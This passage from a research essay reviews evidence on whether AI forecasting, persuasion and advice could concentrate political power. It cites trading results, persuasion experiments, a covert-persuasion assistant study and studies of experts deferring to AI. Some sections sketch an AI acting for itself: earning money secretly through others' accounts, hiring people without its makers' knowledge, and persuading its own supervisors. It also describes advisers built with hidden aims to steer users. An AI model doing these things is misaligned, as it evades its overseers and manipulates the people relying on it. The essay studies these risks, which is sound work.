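| FutureSearch, Kalshi | Simulated | February–August 2026 | +49.8% |
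| FutureSearch, Kalshi | Real | June–August 2026 | +5.9% |
| FutureSearch, Polymarket | Simulated | April–August 2026 | −19.6% |
| FutureSearch, large US companies' shares | Simulated | August 2025–August 2026 | +27.5% (market index: +23.5%) |
| Six general models, Kalshi | Real | January–March 2026 | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Six general models, Polymarket | Real | February–March 2026 | −1.1% on average |

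None of FutureSearch's 70 real-money bets had settled, so its gain came entirely from changes in the prices of open bets. The biggest win on its list of prediction-market positions was $26,609, from a bet against the favourite for mayor of Seoul. FutureSearch put the favourite's chance of winning at 87%, but the bet was still attractive because the market price implied 90%. Showing skill takes a far longer record when a portfolio gains this much from one unlikely event.

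The share portfolio bought companies that the AI considered undervalued and bet against those it considered overvalued. In May, FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported that the portfolio had an alpha of 21%, meaning the annual return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. By August the figure had fallen to 10.9%. The portfolio's volatility implies a standard error of about 13 percentage points over a single year, so the result could easily be luck. It also excludes trading and borrowing costs.

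The six models in *Prediction Arena* are now several generations old, and they lacked the specialised research tools that Preseen and FutureSearch use. They also paid the gap between buying and selling prices, often 2 to 5 cents on a contract worth at most $1, which can use up the profit from a small forecasting edge.

A good forecaster can also lose money by betting badly. Wang and colleagues replayed the same archive of AI forecasts under different betting rules. Betting a flat $10 on every contract that looked favourable lost 10.7%. Staking more where the AI disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%, because the largest disagreements included confident mistakes. Stricter filters and the quarter-Kelly rule produced a gain of 15.9%, but on only 42 trades. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than saying 50% every time, so the gain is weak evidence of foresight.

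*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on thousands of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies. About 43% of their positions rose at least 3% within a day, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. The researchers also gave leading models the same 416 trading situations and could not tell which models made better decisions. In this kind of short-term trading, having the best model may bring no advantage.

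### Luck, selection and the size of the market

Astral Codex Ten met the founders at a prediction-market conference, where people who had lost their $35 had little reason to mention it. Still, Summer's profit is unlikely to be pure luck. A gambler with no edge who bets at fair prices has at most a one in 54,000 chance of ever multiplying her money 54,000-fold. If a million people tried, we would expect at most about 18 to succeed. Preseen's forecasting system has also won two Metaculus contests, one of them against humans.

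The profit wouldn't require astonishing foresight, either. With the edge in the Kelly example, a typical gambler would turn $35 into $1.9 million in about 540 bets, or two to three a day for seven months. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI mainly helps with speed and diligence. A skilled human might spend hours finding a mispriced contract and bet a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can search hundreds of markets every week.

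The founder did not expect to multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have given him more than $100 billion. He said that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest, as Kyle's model predicts.

Institutional trading on Kalshi has since grown, from $622.7 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October, according to company figures that Chernikova reports. But trading volume counts the same money every time it changes hands. Sports contracts and combination bets also made up about 85% of the exchange's volume in the following weeks, while finance and economics made up less than 1%, so an AI that is very good at predicting wars would find few people to bet against.

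Traders' losses give a better idea of how much there is to win. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) found that professionals captured most of the profits. On Polymarket, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on the November midterm elections, roughly $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Some automated profits don't depend on foresight. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices.

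These sums could make a few people rich, but they are far too small to buy control of a large country. They matter more if an AI is acting for itself. A few million dollars, earned through accounts in other people's names, would let it rent computers and hire people without its makers' knowledge.

Markets for shares, bonds and currencies are much deeper. An extra return of one percentage point on $100 billion is $1 billion a year. Public evidence may understate what AI can do there, because a firm with an edge has good reason to hide it. Published records leave out failed traders and perhaps the most successful ones too. They don't show that AI has produced a fortune large enough to threaten a government, but they don't rule out that a private fund is building one.

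### What nobody can foresee

Better reasoning can't reveal a cause that nobody has observed. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A confusing ballot in one county was enough to change the result. The night before, a perfect reasoner with every poll would still have put Bush's chance near 50%, and could not have expected to profit from a contract priced at 50 cents that paid $1 if he won.

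The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with them about AI but has found no decisive refutation of this prediction, and expects the next two years of results to settle it.

In some systems, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends it by only about twenty days.

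Even a modest amount of unpredictability sharply reduces what a forecaster can earn. In the Kelly example, if the best possible estimate is 52% instead of 60%, the edge is a fifth as large and the right stake is 4% of wealth. Wealth then grows about 25 times more slowly, taking about 870 bets to double instead of 34.

Private data, such as a general's messages, can extend this limit. Someone seeking power can also choose plans that work whoever wins a close contest, such as funding both candidates, but rivals can do that without AI.

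## How far AI persuasion changes minds, in experiments and outside them

Premise 2 is that AI can shift people's beliefs and choices enough to matter politically. The evidence is strong in one setting, where researchers pay people to discuss a policy by text. There, the best AI systems change people's minds more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. But few people have such conversations unless someone pays them. When researchers had an AI work its arguments into eight weeks of everyday chats, it moved opinion only about a tenth as much as one open debate did.

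### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group.

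To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

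| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment. By that comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

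AI moved people by about 13 points. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive of the 275 humans moved people by an estimated four points less than AI did on average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans from the different groups.

The fourth experiment measured giving. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to get people to donate to the same charity. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (An earlier version of the paper said nearly three times.)

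In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away pennies may be weak evidence about real donations. The participants were also spending money they had just received. When the researchers offered them a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

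### Why AI won

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close this gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

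When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

At equal speed, AI argued about as well as a well-prepared champion. Its advantage came from saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted people's views. This is only a correlation, with several possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

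The set-up probably held the humans back somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The result may also not carry over to speech, since a listener can't take in 294 words in a second.

This explanation matters for premise 3, the claim that defenders cannot cancel AI's gains. If AI were more persuasive because of some insight into people that humans lack, opponents would have to find that insight themselves. Volume is much easier to copy, because an opposing campaign can produce just as many claims with an ordinary commercial model. These experiments therefore show an advantage for people with AI over people without it.

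### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

A year earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Each of 76,977 British adults talked with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to see which most affected how persuasive they were.

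| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, with the model's size about the same | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
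| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The second and third rows concern post-training, the training and adjustment developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. To choose among draft replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which one would change the person's mind most.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and party, but no method added more than one point. The experiments don't show what a company could do with years of someone's private messages, which would reveal far more about them.

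The results partly support and partly undercut premise 4, the claim that few actors hold the capability. Choosing among drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Many models of this size run on a laptop, so a small group could build an equally persuasive model. But the biggest gain in the table came from training methods that OpenAI has not disclosed. A company that found a much better method could keep it secret for some time.

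### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An AI model and professional fact-checkers assessed the claims in the *Levers* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling the newer version to rely on facts and evidence made it even more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average in the experiments.

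The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims added no persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model that is trying to say as much as possible runs out of solid facts and uses weaker ones.

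In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Someone who wants to persuade people therefore gains little by telling an AI to lie or by checking its claims. If she trains it only to persuade, it may become less truthful without her asking for that. But some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, so developers can make an AI both persuasive and accurate.

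### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's mind about a candidate is harder than changing it about a policy, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this during the American, Canadian and Polish national elections of 2024 and 2025 in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, instead attribute the larger shift, of 3.9 points, to Trump voters. The effects had weakened a month later but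 not disappeared.

Smithsonian magazine reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics produced shifts of 10 to 14 points. Scientific American adds that the chatbots were less persuasive when they offered no evidence, and that those arguing for right-leaning candidates made many more false claims in all three countries.

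*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth) reports that a short conversation with a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a television advertisement, based on a comparison with advertisements in earlier studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two within the same experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, and found no advantage for AI. In the first experiment, a chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved it by 0.35. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

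The chatbots' instructions may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on training materials for canvassers, so their chatbots listened, showed compassion and built rapport. These chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about the length of a single reply from the AI systems in the 2026 experiments. In the *Levers* experiments, a strategy based on this kind of canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

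A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the results varied widely, mostly with the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore little evidence of how persuasive a recent model can be in a live conversation full of facts.

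### From points on a scale to votes

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points or that a tenth of people moved a hundred, so it should not be read as 10% of people changing sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares the average effect in the *Levers* study to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

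A shift in opinion changes more votes when more people are near the middle. Suppose a chatbot moves every voter four points towards a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, and people vote for her if they end up above 50. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, 4% of them change their vote. If instead 45% of voters are below 20, 45% are above 80, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly between, the same shift changes about 0.7% of votes.

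Myers and Rosenbluth report that about one person in ten in the *Nature* study switched their voting preference in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States. These proportions are close to the average shifts in points, as would be expected if participants' initial preferences were spread evenly along the scale. But participants answered the survey minutes after the conversation, and the study did not measure how they voted.

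The effects of these conversations fade. In the *Levers* study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. It's impressive that one 14-minute chat had any effect ten months later, but a conversation in January would still do little for an election in November. A campaign would have to reach people late or repeatedly.

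Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do. That research also found that conversations packed with information, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Getting people to listen

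In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part, but a campaign has to find its own audience. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. This study is the source of the claim that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI.

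The other 8,000 scrolled past an advertisement, as people usually do. The figure therefore gives an idea of what a campaign could expect from buying advertisements, but it doesn't measure how many people would refuse to talk to an AI if asked. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' assumptions, 57,000 votes.

Whether AI is cheaper than advertising also depends on those assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assume that the chatbot works as well in real life as in their experiments, where an effect of about five percentage points remained after five weeks, but that only 1% of the video's experimental effect survives in real life. That 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked.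 The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost of video advertisements to about $7 per vote, well below the estimate for the chatbot.

Campaigns had a chance to try the technology in the November 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one that used AI chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those, or two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. These people may have been easy to persuade, or they may have been people who enjoy arguing about politics and don't change their minds.

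Tadepalli also looks for an effect on election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence against an effect, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also paid for advertisements rather than the long conversations that worked in experiments.

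Covert influence operations have also gained little from using AI. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that used its models, and Tadepalli notes that none of them gained a real audience. Some had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, and lists like this contain only the operations that someone caught, so a successful one would be less likely to appear.

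### Eight weeks of covert argument

The company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to persuade. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A more careful company might have its chatbot wait for a suitable moment and add only a sentence or two. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

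They built an AI assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and paid registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

- One group kept the ordinary assistant.
- A second group got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
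- The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers picked basic income because few people hold firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers differ), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effects are 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

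The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on votes runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points, so the true effect might have been zero or several times larger than the estimate. The 21-point figure partly reflects how the researchers counted votes. They treated a neutral answer as a vote against, so someone who moved one step from neutral to mild support counted as a changed vote.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in its group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The assistant probably still had more chances than it would in ordinary life, because the researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

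Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The passages that mentioned basic income typically ran to 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the earlier finding that AI persuades through volume, because an assistant that has to be discreet can't say much about the subject.

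The comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the *Levers* study, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

Velez and colleagues also found that users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they used it just as much during the study, when they were being paid. A company could have its assistant argue harder or more often, but it would risk losing customers and attracting attention.

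Even one percentage point can decide a close election. If a fifth of voters used such an assistant and it moved their votes by one point, a candidate's share would rise by 0.2 points, more than enough to have changed the result in Florida in 2000. But a company can't know in advance which elections will be that close, and Premise 5 requires lasting control, while the winner of an election faces the voters again a few years later.

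### Do the experiments overstate the danger?

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study have agreed to listen, probably don't feel strongly about the issue, and trust the AI by default. A doorstep canvasser has none of these advantages. Study participants also hear only one side, while voters in a real campaign can expect the other side to respond.

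Linch accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. He rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion overall. He defines persuasion much more broadly than changing opinions in a chat, to include building relationships, directing attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies. Few experiments cover any of these other skills.

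Lack of trust is perhaps the weakest of these obstacles, since two studies found no sign that people resist an argument just because it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they ended up more persuaded. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

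People who think experiments understate the danger have three main replies. The first is that the models are old by the time a study appears. This is true, but if the *Levers* estimate still holds, ten times more computing power adds less than two points to a model's persuasive effect, and a better model doesn't make anyone more willing to talk politics. New training methods could make a much bigger difference, and experiments on last year's models wouldn't reveal it.

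Another reply is that manipulators, unlike researchers, don't have to behave ethically. Linch cites an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI invented personal histories, including one as a trauma counsellor. Its accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, where contractors judged similar arguments, the same model did better than about 78%. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't prove that lying helped. And everyone who posts on this forum has asked for an argument, which removes the obstacle Simon considers hardest.

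The third reply is that experiments are short, while an assistant might talk to someone for years and earn her trust. Velez and colleagues partly tested this and found limited support. The covert effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant beforehand, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance. The study lasted twelve weeks and used a new assistant, so we can't learn much from it about the effect of talking to a familiar one for ten years. Its instructions were also deliberately mild, and it used ordinary models with no special training in persuasion.

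*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) is mainly about future AI. Linch thinks AI could soon become more persuasive than the best humans, and that this ability would be central to many of the earliest ways an AI could take over. Better persuasion alone would not solve the problem of reaching the public, but an AI acting for itself might only have to convince the few people who supervise it, and they talk to it as part of their job.

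People using a loyal AI to persuade others have the best opportunities when those others ask it for help with a decision. PsyPost reports a University of Washington experiment in which people played a mayor dividing a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted their plan to a chatbot, which in some versions had a political bias, and could discuss the plan with it before finalising it. After a few exchanges, people were more likely to mirror the chatbot's bias, whichever party they had favoured at the start. The chatbot did not need to steer the conversation towards politics, because the user had already asked for its opinion.

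Voters seldom discuss elections with AI assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.5% rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every five months.

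## How people defer to AI advice

People who get good advice from an AI may begin to adopt its views on questions they have not settled for themselves. This *deference* lets an AI influence people without arguing politics with them, and nobody has to win their attention first because they asked for the advice. In experiments, people often defer to AI on questions where they have no strong view, but those experiments did not test whether people would also defer on who should hold power.

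### Why useful advice might earn too much trust

Suppose a finance minister works with an AI assistant for a year. It finds an error in a tax forecast, drafts a bill that survives a court challenge, and warns her of a strike two weeks before it starts. She can check each of these results, and she learns to trust the assistant. Then it advises her not to send her chief negotiator to the next trade talks, because he is too close to the other side. She can't easily check whether he is, but she follows the advice because the assistant has been right about so much else.

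Checking the assistant's advice would also slow her down. If it makes 50 recommendations a day, checking each for 20 minutes would take almost 17 hours. Rivals who trust their own assistants will get more done, so she is under pressure to stop checking. A second opinion may not help, because her chief of staff and her favourite think tank may use the same assistant. If she asks it to argue against its own advice, it still selects the counterarguments she sees.

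This argument requires a very competent AI with a hidden aim, whether its makers gave it that aim or it is acting for itself. The AI doesn't have to be unusually good at persuasion.

The minister mistakenly treats a good record as evidence of loyalty. Suppose a competent assistant gets 95% of checkable questions right and an incompetent one gets 60%. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the odds that her assistant is competent have risen nearly 10,000-fold. But a competent assistant with a secret loyalty would answer the same questions correctly to keep her trust, so the record doesn't change the odds that a competent assistant is disloyal.

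Some people instead become more suspicious of AI because of the work they can check. In Lopopolo (2026), *Aligned to whom?*, a software engineer says he has never been happy with the code AI models write by default. He is expert enough to see the flaws, so he hesitates to trust the same models on accounting or law, where he couldn't see them. He worries about users who lack this warning because they have never watched an AI work in a field they know well.

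Governments already depend on human advisers whose interests differ from their own. A general may exaggerate a military threat, and an economist may have political leanings, but democracies have survived them. AI advice would be more dangerous if it replaced more of the decision-maker's own thinking. A general advises a minister on one subject, and the minister also hears from the general's critics. An AI assistant might summarise every document the minister reads, including the critics' letters, and might also advise the rest of the cabinet. If ministers use AI only as one more technical expert, the problem looks much like the one governments already have.

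### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of deference among professionals, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data, to test whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, describes this as the usual assumption.

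Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. At the end, the analyst had to recommend expanding the programme or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the four choices they had to make along the way:

- They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost.
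- They could compare farms' yields directly, adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare how much yields had changed.
- They could assess the programme for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms enrolled in it.
- They could weight farms by how much they produced or count every farm equally.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts made four choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which side an AI agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

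On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so some of those choices must be ones the analysts would have made anyway. The researchers' main estimate accounts for this by comparing how often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean, in percentage points | p-value |
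|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Making a particular final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after taking one | +53 | below 0.001 |

Assuming nobody chose an option to defy the agent, the first row implies that the coin flip determined about 72% of the analytical choices. Some of these analysts had no prior opinion, but those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

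The direct effect on the final recommendation is much less certain and could be due to chance. But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With only 50 people, the pattern may be partly luck. If it is real, an adviser could steer a decision while still leaving the client to make it, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by setting the agenda.

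When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that nobody guessed the agent had been assigned a side. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

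The agent seems to have succeeded mostly by speaking first and presenting one side. In 77% of the decisions, it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. It rarely explained why a competent person might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Professionals are open to this kind of influence without AI too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with altered asking prices. The prices affected the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Anthropic's trial had no group working with a human colleague, so it doesn't show whether an opinionated person would have been just as influential.

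Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the result doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted bad advice. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The data were synthetic, no real farmer depended on the answer, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. A repeat could easily produce a figure well below 86%. But an effect of 72 points across about 200 decisions is far larger than chance could plausibly produce, so only a very different result would overturn the main finding.

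### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was bad for the person receiving it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their experiment in September 2026. They asked 233 people to imagine everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. The worse products included one that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The worse responses to the fight included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

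Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser, and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had an adviser with the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional decisions, 42% of ratings moved towards a harmful choice after people talked to either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% after they talked to the neutral one. In the purchase decisions, about 60% did so with the manipulative advisers. The preprint gives two figures for the neutral adviser in those decisions, 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the journal version's estimate that the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five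 to eight times.

Most people who received bad advice still found the adviser helpful. For purchases, 87% said so when the adviser had a hidden aim and 79% when it also used the psychological tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The tactics did not make more people switch to a harmful option, but they seemed to make people more suspicious. In the purchase decisions, 29% of people exposed to the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked directly, compared with 13% when the adviser had only the hidden aim. A manipulator might therefore do better by giving an AI a hidden aim without the psychological tactics.

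The choices were hypothetical, so a participant who accepted bad advice lost nothing. People are probably more careful with their own money, though perhaps not careful enough to reject bad advice. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*, a German news report, describes an experiment with 3,700 people in which AI could help investors or lead them to the worse fund.

Warning people that an AI is biased may not protect them from its influence. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had participants write about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The AI gave no direct advice, but its suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved towards that side, and most had not noticed the bias. Telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

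### Saying "I don't know"

AI advice seems to make people who are unsure of an answer less willing to wait, ask around or decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With AI advice available, people almost stopped declining. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but their confidence nearly doubled.

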